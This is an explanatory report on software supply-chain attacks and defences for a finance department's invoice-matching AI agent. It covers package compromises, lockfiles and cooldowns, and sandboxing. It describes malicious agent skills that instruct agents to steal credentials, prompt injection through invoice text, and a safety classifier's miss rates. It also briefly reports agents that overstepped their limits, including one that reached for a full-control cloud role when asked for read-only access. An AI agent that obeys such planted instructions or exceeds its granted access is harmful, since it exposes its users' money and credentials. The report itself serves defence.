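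A rebuilder also needs machines, staff and the right tools for every operating system it supports, and its copies come out later than the originals. Users who install those copies have to trust the rebuilder instead of the original build system. Rebuilding all 61 packages would be excessive for a finance department.

An easier version of the same check is possible for small packages written only in Python. A wheel for such a package is mostly a compressed folder of the source files, so the colleague can unpack it and compare it with the tagged code in the repository. In guardrails-ai 0.10.1, the attacker had added 15 lines to one file, in plain text. Comparing the files would have revealed those lines in a few minutes, provided that someone did so before importing the package. This method works for the exchange-rate package but not for the compiled image library inside the PDF package.

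### How many packages have attestations

npm has supported attestations since April 2023, but many of its most popular packages still lack them. Commit, a service that scores packages, looked at 27 of the most downloaded for *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* and found what the title suggests. An informal audit in April 2026 found provenance for only six of the top 50.

These counts are hard to reconcile because trusted publishing and provenance are different things, and the samples are small and probably overlap only in part. Both samples cover famous packages, whose maintainers have had the most encouragement to adopt the new tools, so the results can't be generalized to obscure ones like the compression package.

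There seems to be no reliable figure for how many users verify attestations. The axios attack suggests that few installations depended on an attestation. The malicious release lacked one that its predecessor had, but npm still delivered it for three hours.

So many legitimate packages have no attestations that a company requiring them would have little left to install. It is more practical to treat a missing attestation as normal for a package that has never had one, and as a reason to stop the installation for a package that has. The colleague's inventory needs a column recording whether each package has had an attestation, because otherwise nobody will notice when one disappears.

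### Provenance for skills

Build attestations matter less for skills, because many skills have no build. The `SKILL.md` file in the repository is the same text that the agent reads. The department needs to know who wrote that text, who reviewed it, and whether its own copy has changed.

When the department knows a skill's origin, the best version to record in the inventory is the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of all the repository's files. But a commit can appear at an address under a project's name even if the project's maintainers never accepted it. GitHub lets anyone make a personal copy of a public repository, called a fork, and a commit in the fork is also available under the original repository's address.

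The TanStack attacker used this feature to make part of the malware appear to come from TanStack's repository. TanStack's advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), explains that the attacker needed only a fork to do this, although SafeDep concluded that the attacker must have had write access to the repository. So the colleague should also check that the commit belongs to the project's main branch or one of its releases.

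The folder hash in the inventory shows whether a skill was edited later, but not who wrote it. A company can also keep a copy of the reviewed folder in its own repository and let its agents load skills only from there, so that changes by an outsider cannot reach them. Someone then has to check the original for fixes from time to time.

Signing is less developed. Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that OpenClaw's marketplace does not require authors to sign what they publish. He describes MCPShield, which keeps a lockfile of hashes for MCP server settings, and presents his own tool, SkillFortify, whose lockfile for skills can hold signed attestations. He has left signing itself for a later version.

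In principle, a company can sign its own skills without a special scheme by packing the folder into an archive and using GitHub's existing attestations, which aren't limited to npm or PyPI packages. This would probably add little for the analyst's new invoice skill, because the text is already in the company's private repository, the colleague has approved it, and the server can refuse to load the folder if its hash differs from the one on the approved list.

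A signature also would not have covered the exchange-rate page that the old skill linked to, because the page was not part of the folder.

### Which attacks a provenance check catches

The table assumes the user knows which repository and release process to expect. "Stopped" means an installer that enforces the check would block the component, and "detected" means someone who examines the evidence would find a problem.

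| Attack | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A lookalike package claims a genuine project's repository | plain-crypto-js | Stopped, because the attacker cannot produce an attestation from that repository |
| A thief uploads directly to a project that normally publishes attestations | axios 1.14.1 | Stopped if the installer requires an attestation, otherwise detected |
| A thief uploads directly to a project that has never published attestations | Any package without them | Missed, though a missing tag in the repository may reveal it |
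| Someone replaces a file after publication | The false Claude Code extension | Detected by comparing its hash with the original's |
| An attacker's code runs inside the real build | TanStack | Missed at level 2, stopped by level 3 isolation, detected by an independent rebuild |
| A thief changes the source and uses the real release process | Red Hat | Missed by build attestations at any level, possibly detected by source records |
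| The genuine maintainer publishes unsafe code | Log4j | Missed |
| Someone edits a skill after its review | A changed step in `SKILL.md` | Detected by a hash of the folder |
| A skill fetches harmful text from a website | A changed exchange-rate page | Missed |

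## Installing and updating without taking in a bad release

The colleague from IT has approved version 4.2.0 of the PDF package, but her approval gives little protection if the next installation fetches a version 4.2.1 uploaded an hour earlier. In several attacks on popular packages in 2026, the malicious release was available for only a few hours and mainly reached people whose computers installed the newest version during that time.

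### The attack on litellm in March 2026

The attack on litellm, one of the gateway libraries the analyst could have chosen, began with a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM, the company behind the package, ran Trivy in its build system. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers pointed the tags of Trivy's GitHub component to a malicious release. Build systems that requested the component by its tag then ran code that collected passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the exposure of litellm's publishing token to Trivy. PyPI advises projects to request such components by commit hash because a hash, unlike a tag, can't be moved to different code.

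On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of litellm directly to PyPI. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.7 ran its hidden code when a program imported litellm's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also contained the `.pth` file, which Python reads every time it starts. Telling pip to accept only wheels would have made no difference, because installation only put the files in place. PyPI's report incorrectly describes the malware as running on install.

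The malware searched for login keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that did not belong to LiteLLM. When it ran on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, it also tried to install a back door on every machine.

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, noticed the attack because his computer froze. An MCP plugin in his code editor had installed litellm as a transitive dependency without his asking for it, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The `.pth` file started a second Python process, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. FutureSearch calls this a bug in the malware, and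 the release might have stayed up longer without it.

PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later, which blocked further downloads. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours 32 minutes they were available.

PyPI links a malicious release of telnyx, a communications company's package, to the same Trivy compromise. The release was available for 3 hours 42 minutes, even though PyPI quarantined it automatically this time. The automatic system acts on reports from a pool of trusted reporters, and the quarantine came nearly two hours after the first report.

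### How many installations took the newest version

PyPI used the download figures to estimate how many litellm users accept whatever version is newest. People install litellm about 15 to 20 million times a week. Taking the midpoint of 17.5 million:

- 17,500,000 installs ÷ 10,080 minutes in a week ≈ 1,740 installs a minute
- 1,740 × 152 minutes ≈ 264,000 installs while the malicious versions were available
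- 119,000 ÷ 264,000 ≈ 45%

The share would be 53% with 15 million installs a week and 39% with 20 million, so PyPI's figure of 40 to 50% is about right for this method. The method is rough, partly because the attack took place around midday in Europe on a Tuesday, when installs may have been above the weekly average, which would make the true share lower. Downloads also include copies fetched by security scanners and mirrors, and one build system can download the same file many times.

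LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, which is shorter than PyPI's figure. At the same average rate, people would have installed all versions of litellm together only about 70,000 times in 40 minutes, well short of the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, so PyPI's figure is more plausible.

### A second attack in October

litellm had another malicious release, version 1.107.0, on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the system and found a GitHub token with full control of the company's repositories.

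A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens by then, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang adds that the first token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway.

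The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, but it acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, escaped the March attack because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the attacker published malicious Docker images too. Users who had fixed their installation to an earlier, clean version were safe both times.

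### The risk for one daily build

Suppose the finance department's server rebuilds the invoice agent from scratch once a day, at a random time, and always installs the newest litellm. The March release was available for 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the build would have had about an 11% chance of installing it.

| Malicious release | Time on the registry | Chance of reaching one random build that day |
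|---|---|---|
| litellm, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | 11% |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | 15% |
| axios 1.14.1 | Roughly 3 hours | 13% |
| litellm, October | 1 hour 43 minutes | 7% |

These chances apply only on the day of an attack. Over all of 2026, a daily build would have had about a 17% chance of installing at least one of the two malicious litellm releases. More frequent builds raise the risk quickly. A team that rebuilt ten times a day at random would have had a 67% chance of installing the March release at least once.

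The analyst's laptop, which keeps its installed versions until someone upgrades them, was in less danger.

A cooldown is a rule against installing versions published less than a set time ago. A three-day cooldown would have reduced every figure in the table to zero, because none of these releases stayed on the registry for three days.

### Recording exact files in a lockfile

The simplest protection is to pin an exact version, as in `litellm==1.82.6`. However, litellm's own dependencies can still change, and the pin doesn't fully determine which file is installed, because a PyPI release can contain several. Someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release until 22 July 2026, when PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than fourteen days old (Robert, 2026).

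A lockfile with hashes closes both gaps. Two of its entries for the invoice agent might look like this:

```text
example-pdf==4.2.0 \
    --hash=sha256:5d41...
example-compression==1.8.2 \
    --hash=sha256:9f2c...
```

pip calculates the hash of each file it downloads and stops if the result differs from the recorded one. These are the usual commands:

| Tool | To create the lockfile | To install from it |
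|---|---|---|
| pip, with pip-tools | `pip-compile --generate-hashes` | `pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt` |
| uv | `uv lock` | `uv sync --locked` |
| npm | `npm install` | `npm ci` |

pip's hash-checking mode requires a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. This makes the requirements file tedious to write by hand, but it ensures that nobody forgets a transitive dependency, such as a compression package. Running `pip freeze` isn't enough because it records names and versions without hashes.

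A lockfile created at 11:30 UTC on 24 March would have listed the malicious litellm with a correct hash. A lockfile also protects only the installations that use it, so one for FutureSearch's own product would not have covered the plugin in the engineer's editor, which installed its dependencies separately.

### Setting a cooldown

The department can set a cooldown once for each user account, and it then applies to every installation by that tool, including one that an editor or coding agent starts. PyPI's report gives the settings for pip and uv. For pip 26.1 or later, they go into `~/.config/pip/pip.conf`:

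```ini
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

For uv, the file is `~/.config/uv/uv.toml`. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* specifies version 0.9.17 or later for a relative period like this one:

```toml
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

`P3D` means three days, and `P7D` would mean a week. npm has had an equivalent since version 11.10.0, according to Willison (2026). It takes a number of days and goes into `~/.npmrc`:

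```ini
min-release-age=3
```

npm's cooldown is off unless someone sets it. Its rival pnpm has refused versions less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026, which would have been long enough for every attack in the table.

These settings may not apply to every account, tool or pip version. The server's service account has its own configuration files, so a cooldown on the analyst's account doesn't protect the server. uv doesn't read pip's settings, so a coding agent that tends to use uv needs a separate cooldown setting. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) reports that pip applies the cooldown to installations from the new `pylock.toml` lockfile format only in version 26.2 and later.

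Many companies also install packages through an internal mirror. Choy (2026), in *ARTIFACTORY*, warns that the cooldown options in pip and uv may not work behind one such product unless an administrator turns on a feature that passes on upload dates. One way to test the setup is to request an exact version published that morning. If it installs, the cooldown isn't working.

### The case against waiting

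A cooldown delays repairs as well as attacks. A late repair can be very expensive, as it was for Equifax, whose 2017 breach began with a missed patch. Companies may now have less time to patch, because attackers with AI agents can immediately learn from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes, as Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*. LiteLLM therefore sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before making them public, but this helps only the organisations that use that registry.

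Everyone else needs a way to let urgent fixes through. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, ignore the cooldown for security updates by default. With pip, a person can lift it for one command:

```text
pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D example-pdf==4.2.1
```

This also lifts the cooldown for any dependencies the command installs, so the colleague should check which other versions would change. uv can limit the exception to a single package. A permanent exemption is riskier because, as Robert points out, it removes the protection exactly where it may be needed.

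An exception should require a published security advisory, since an attacker can call any release a security fix. It also helps to ask whether an outsider could reach the flaw. Suppliers send the department PDFs every day, so a flaw that a crafted PDF could exploit should be fixed at once, while a flaw in a feature the agent never uses can wait a week.

Cooldowns also don't protect against malware that goes undiscovered past the waiting period, and some packages stayed malicious for years. The short times in the table may be misleading, because attacks that are still undetected can't appear there. But publishing a clean version first, as with plain-crypto-js, doesn't get around a cooldown, because the cooldown counts each version's age separately.

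Cooldowns may work only because other people don't use them. If everyone waited three days, perhaps nobody would notice an attack until the fourth day. The March attack supports this view, since it was discovered because someone installed the release early and their computer froze.

Discovery did not always depend on victims in this way. Security researchers regularly scan new uploads to PyPI, and an outside researcher told TanStack about its attack. Maintainers may also notice a release they didn't make. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the delay as time for security vendors and the wider community to find problems. Malware that scanners don't recognise would probably go undetected for longer if everyone waited, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer. With nearly half of litellm's installations taking the newest version, universal waiting is still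 far off, and a finance department has no duty to test new releases for others.

### What npm 12 refuses by default

Lockfiles and cooldowns control which versions a computer installs. npm version 12, released in July 2026, also restricts what a package can do during installation. It skips dependencies' install scripts, and it blocks direct and transitive dependencies from Git repositories or web addresses outside the registry unless the user allows them.

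*npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm 12 also blocks the builds npm used to start automatically for any package containing a `binding.gyp` file, even if the package declared no install script. Attackers used such files to run code during installation and get past scanners that checked only the declared scripts.

If a package needed a skipped script to compile part of itself, the installation still succeeds, but the package may fail later when a program uses it. Teams can turn on `strict-allow-scripts` to make the installation fail instead.

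`npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` lists the packages with unapproved scripts and the command each would run. It does not show what those commands do, such as which files they read or whether they use the network. Somebody still has to read the script before approving it, and a developer trying to fix a broken program before a deadline may approve it without reading it.

The new default would have stopped the install script in plain-crypto-js, but not the same code in a file that a program later imports.

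### Approving a release before it becomes public

npm is also trying to make stolen publishing tokens less useful. With staged publishing, an automated system can upload a release, but the release becomes public only after a person approves it with two-factor authentication. A thief who has only the token can prepare a malicious version but can't deliver it to anyone.

Maintainers can still choose other methods. According to The Hacker News (2026), npm plans to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing releases directly in January 2027, but will still let them stage releases.

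The protection depends on who gives the approval. LiteLLM required a second approval in October, but the attacker used a stolen token to provide it. npm requires two-factor authentication, which makes this harder but may not stop an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer, as in the axios attack. Approval also adds little protection if the maintainer doesn't look at the contents of the staged release.

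### sckit: malware that waits until someone uses the code

On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, a company that makes memory software for AI agents. One was an npm plugin that connects the OpenClaw agent to MemTensor's memory service. The other was MemoryOS, a Python package. Both contained sckit, a program that steals passwords and keys.

sckit reportedly did not run during installation. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) explains that the npm plugin launched it when the agent's gateway started and again whenever the agent recalled something from memory. During a recall, the plugin also passed the user's prompt to the malware. The Python package launched it as soon as a program imported the `memos` module. Blocking install scripts therefore had no effect, as Antipov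 (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, points out.

The npm versions alternated between malicious and clean. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 contained sckit, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 did not. A careful reviewer would have correctly approved 0.1.24, but that approval would have been valid only for that version.

sckit could also publish infected packages with the tokens it stole, but Antipov reports that researchers had confirmed only the two MemTensor packages and found no evidence of wider spread.

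A lockfile from before the attack or a long enough cooldown would have protected users. The malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News reported on them on 23 September, but were gone by 28 September. A three-day cooldown might have let one through, depending on when npm removed them, while a seven-day cooldown would have been enough. A week seems better for a finance department that can bypass the cooldown for urgent fixes.

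### Skills that change after a review

Skills can turn malicious in an update, just as packages can. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that the security company Zenity found on skills.sh. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once the copies had many downloads, the attackers added instructions that told agents to collect and send out login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

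One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person can install a skill many times and the report does not separate installs before the change from those after it. The marketplace removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users still have to delete the copies on their own computers by hand.

These skills would have passed a review on the first day, and their later download counts would have made them look even safer. A department would have avoided the new instructions by keeping its reviewed copy, but automatic updates would have installed them unless someone read the changes first.

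Keeping a fixed copy of the folder is not enough if the skill depends on something outside it. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security company showed how a skill's remote content can change after a review.

### A rule for production

For anything that can affect payments, the department can require the agent to use a fixed copy of each component and to fetch no instructions while it runs. The department can also require a new review for any change to a component.

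For packages, the fixed copy is the set of files listed in the lockfile. For skills, it is the reviewed folder in the company's own repository, with its hash on the approved list. The agent's account should not have permission to edit either, because otherwise a malicious component could change the record.

The agent still has to fetch information while it runs, including invoices and exchange rates. For an exchange rate, the department can use a short script that fetches the rate, checks that it is a number within a plausible range, and passes on nothing else, so the agent never reads the web page's text. Invoices are harder because the agent has to read their text, and any supplier could write an instruction to the agent in one.

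A new review need not start from the beginning. If someone changes two lines of the invoice-matching skill, the colleague can compare the two versions in a few minutes and ask whether those lines give the agent anything new to do. For packages, she could follow a monthly routine:

1. On a test machine without real passwords, create a new lockfile with a seven-day cooldown.
2. Compare it with the old one and look into any package that is new or has changed its publisher or release process.
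3. Run the agent on the thirty old invoices and compare the results with the analyst's original matches.
4. Install from the new lockfile on the server, and keep the old one in case the update causes problems.

The second step could have caught the axios attack even without a cooldown, since plain-crypto-js would have appeared as a new package that nobody had asked for. The test machine matters because the third step imports every package the agent uses, which would run malware like sckit.

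The rule doesn't work for the hosted language model, because its provider can change the model without giving the department a file to compare. The colleague can choose a named model version, if the provider offers one, and repeat the invoice test each week. The test could show that the agent has started to match invoices differently, though with thirty invoices it would detect only fairly large changes.

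## Limiting what a component can do to money, data and operations

Even with this routine, the department should assume that a bad component will eventually get in. Reviewers get tired, scanners miss attacks, and the TanStack releases would have passed the colleague's provenance check. So she goes back to the inventory column that lists what each component can reach. For nearly every package, the entry is "everything the service account can reach".

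The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program and account only the access its task requires. This limits what an attacker gets, but it doesn't make an attack less likely.

### Money: the attack on chalk and debug

On 8 September 2025, the JavaScript developer Josh Junon received an email, supposedly from npm, telling him to update his two-factor authentication. He entered his password and one-time code on a fake login page. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers then used his account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The best known were chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints messages for programmers.

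The code was written to run in the browsers of people who visited websites built with these packages. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes how the code sat between the page and the visitor's cryptocurrency wallet. When the visitor made a payment, the code replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one belonging to the attacker before the visitor signed, and the page still looked normal.

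The attackers stole very little. Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security researchers, counted about five cents' worth of ether and $20 of an obscure coin, according to The Defiant. TAG Security's *npm phishing campaign* puts the total at $500 as of the next day. The difference may come partly from counting everything in the attackers' wallets, whether or not it was stolen. Protos' *Explained* found just over $900 in the main wallet, but about half of that was ether that arrived the next morning and coins that people had sent to attract attention.

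The download count was a poor guide to the likely loss. The packages were downloaded two billion times a week, or about 24 million times in the roughly two hours the malicious versions were available, but that figure includes every version. Most projects pin their dependencies and kept receiving old, clean versions. A theft also required a website to publish an update containing the malicious code, and a visitor to make a cryptocurrency payment there before anyone removed the code. Programs that used the packages only on a server were at much lower risk. Security researchers had also publicly warned people to stop making transactions.

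Wiz found at least one of the targeted packages in 99% of the cloud environments it monitors, and the malicious code in at least 10%. So the loss was small mainly because the attackers chose a narrow way to steal, rather than because companies kept the code out. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes this attack and the one on axios to the same group, with medium confidence. If that is right, the group's next attack on a famous package, axios, installed a remote-access trojan, which is useful to an attacker on almost any machine.

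### Approving payments where the component cannot interfere

According to Parameter, people with hardware wallets were safe because they had to confirm each transaction on a small separate device. Code in a browser can't change what the device displays, but the owner still has to read the address. A lookalike address could fool someone who compares only the first few characters.

The finance department has no such separation. Its manager approves payments from a list that the agent produced. A malicious package inside the agent could change an account number in the payment file without changing the list, so the manager would unknowingly approve the altered payment.

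A safer process takes the payee and the amount out of the agent's hands:

1. The agent proposes invoice numbers only. The accounting system looks up the supplier's bank details and the amount in its own records, which the agent's account can't edit.
2. When a supplier is new or its bank details change, a person calls the supplier on a number already on file before anyone pays.
3. Someone other than the person who prepared the batch releases it on the bank's own website, from a computer that doesn't run the agent. The bank enforces a daily limit.

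A bad component could still propose paying a genuine invoice twice, but the money would go to a real supplier, who could return it. The process would not catch a fake invoice that somebody has already entered in the accounting system under an approved supplier's name.

### Data: a mail server that copied every message

Postmark is a service that sends email for companies. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that version 1.0.16 had one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. Emails sent through such a server can include invoices and password resets. Paubox reported that Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

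Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so guessed that about 300 organisations were affected. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives only about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Koi also describes a tool that people had relied on for months, whereas Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says the package was first published on 15 September and the malicious version two days later. The number of victims is unknown and may be much smaller than 300.

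Restricting which network addresses the server can connect to would not, on its own, have stopped the copies, because they left through Postmark's own service, which the server had to reach to do its job. The mail service itself would have to restrict who can receive messages. The analyst's agent only needs to report unmatched invoices to colleagues, so the company's mail system can refuse any message from the agent's account to an outside address. A program that writes to customers can't be restricted this way, but someone can still check the mail log for an address that keeps receiving copies.

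The agent should also have less data to leak. It has been reading the whole shared mailbox since March but needs only the invoices. A mail rule can copy those to a separate folder, and the agent's account can be limited to that folder. The agent also doesn't need suppliers' bank details to match by invoice number and amount.

### Data: a skill that sent requests through the attacker's proxy

A proxy is a computer that passes on traffic between two others. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, describe a stock-analysis skill that sent every request for market data through a proxy whose address and password were in the skill's text. The proxy's owner could see which shares the user was asking about, along with portfolio identifiers and session tokens, and could change the answers on the way back. (Where a request was encrypted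 all the way to the data provider, the proxy would have seen its destination but not its contents.)

The whole attack was one line of configuration. It worked without the skill reading a local file or running a shell command, so someone looking for suspicious code could easily have missed it. An investor could lose more money from a false price than from a leaked one.

A limit on outgoing connections works well here, because the attacker's proxy is an address that the skill has no good reason to use. The rule for the invoice agent's server could be as short as this:

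```text
allow   accounting system
allow   mail provider
allow   language model provider
allow   exchange-rate provider
deny    everything else
```

The company has to enforce the rule in its own firewall or proxy, outside the agent, because a malicious component with the agent's rights might be able to change the agent's settings. The colleague can test the rule by trying to open some other website from the server, which should fail. If the server also has to install packages, it can get them from an internal mirror instead of the open internet.

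Attackers can still send stolen data through addresses a company allows, such as GitHub, which few software companies could block. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code in nx, a set of development tools with up to six million downloads a week. According to Krebs on Security, the code collected login keys and tokens from developers' machines and published them in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account.

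### Operations: why attackers go after credentials

Build servers, cloud accounts and clusters are popular targets because each gives access to many other systems. A build server may hold the keys for publishing software and installing it in production. An attacker with access to a cloud account can read stored files, start new machines and create more accounts. A cluster holds passwords for all the programs it runs, which is presumably why the litellm malware tried to spread to every machine in the cluster.

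Many of these secrets are in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Li and colleagues point out that these variables hold keys for several services in one place, and that reading them leaves no trace in the file system. The PDF package could read all of the agent's environment variables with one line of code.

Attackers use malicious skills for similar purposes. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 82 that hid an attack behind a seemingly useful purpose. Of these, 35 mainly stole credentials and 34 installed malicious programs. One was presented as a tool for preparing projects for release, but it uploaded every configuration and key file it could find to "team shared storage" without asking for confirmation. The study's detector checks the skills' instructions, not their scripts, so it would miss many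 attacks of other kinds.

A stolen credential often leads to others. A developer's GitHub token may let a thief edit a build process that can request a cloud login, and that login can be used to read a database password. The attack on Trivy spread this way to litellm, and then to the cloud accounts of litellm's users.

Three measures make such a chain harder to follow.

**Short-lived credentials.** Instead of a stored password, a program can use a token that expires after, say, an hour, as in trusted publishing. A thief who copies the token can't log in with it the next day. But malware that is still running can request a new token whenever the program can, and an attacker can use a token before it expires, as the TanStack attacker did by using one immediately.

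**Separate service accounts** limit what a thief can read with one stolen login. For example, one account can read the invoice folder and another can read the list of open invoices. This works only if the code for each account runs as a separate program, because every package in a program can read all the logins that program holds.

The colleague therefore splits the agent in two. One program opens the PDFs and has no passwords or network connection. It returns the supplier, number, date and amount for each invoice. The second program has the logins and does the matching, but it never loads the PDF package or receives the full text of an invoice. The split also makes prompt injection harder, because a supplier can no longer slip a paragraph of instructions into the second program's input. That program should still reject an invoice number two hundred characters long, since it could contain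 instructions.

**Builds without production secrets.** The department's monthly routine already tests updates on a machine without real passwords, and the machine that builds the agent shouldn't hold any either. A separate process can put the finished program on the server, which requires production access but doesn't require running the packages. Malicious code in a release would have very little to steal on the test machine, though it could still do harm when the program starts in production.

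### What sandboxes enforce

For an agent on a laptop, a sandbox can provide several of these limits at once. The operating system lets the agent, and any program it starts, use only certain folders and network addresses. These restrictions apply even if a malicious instruction tricks the model.

In December 2025, security researchers built a skill that was supposed to make GIF images but also downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. Li and colleagues explain that the user had to approve the skill only once, after which it could write files, download programs and open connections without further approval. A sandbox limited to a folder of images, with no network access, would have blocked the download and kept the ransomware away from anything outside that folder.

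Isolation in Claude Code is optional, and setting it up takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. For example, a sandbox that includes the user's home folder also includes the login keys stored there.

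### What permission prompts leave to judgement

Coding agents have traditionally asked the user before running a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let people approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer. The software professionals in that study also described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. Permission to edit a folder therefore limits where an agent works much more than what it does there.

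Anthropic now leaves most of these decisions to a second model. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen another mode. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the current project. For most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, a classifier checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read, so neither can directly influence its decision.

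In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked it. A cloud login with narrower permissions would have made this impossible, with no need to judge whether to allow the action.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. It also let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. When it missed a harmful action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

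In a later evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate was only 0.09% when the latest Claude models ran without it. The results for a competitor are more informative about the value of such checks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated.

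Neither a prompt nor a classifier would have helped much against postmark-mcp, because the server added the extra recipient in its own code after the agent requested an ordinary email. Similarly, approving `python3 match_invoices.py` approves whatever its packages do. The limits at the mail service and the firewall still apply in both cases.

### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

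Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 and still missed 110.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace the prompts. The testers were also working in someone else's test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. Still, the refusal rate fell so far within a single session that it seems unlikely ordinary users read every prompt.

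Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of prompts, which might be right if nearly all the commands are safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, perhaps because they pay more attention to plans or because plans need changing more often.

Users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

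The invoice agent runs on a server while the analyst is on holiday, so approval prompts are not a realistic safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The department should ask for approval only for the few actions that matter, such as a change of bank details, and show the reviewer the old and new details.

### Two harmless skills that do harm together

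Suppose the analyst adds a skill that saves a summary of each supplier's invoices in a shared folder. A colleague in sales has a skill that publishes new files from that folder on a website for business partners. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with either skill on its own, but an agent with both would publish what the company pays its suppliers.

Attackers can also deliberately split an attack across several components. AWS has seen cases where one package holds encrypted data that looks like a settings file, another holds the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, fetches and runs the result. Each looks harmless to a scanner that checks packages one at a time. Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that their detector for skills has the same weakness and could miss an innocent-looking skill that tells the agent to install a malicious one.

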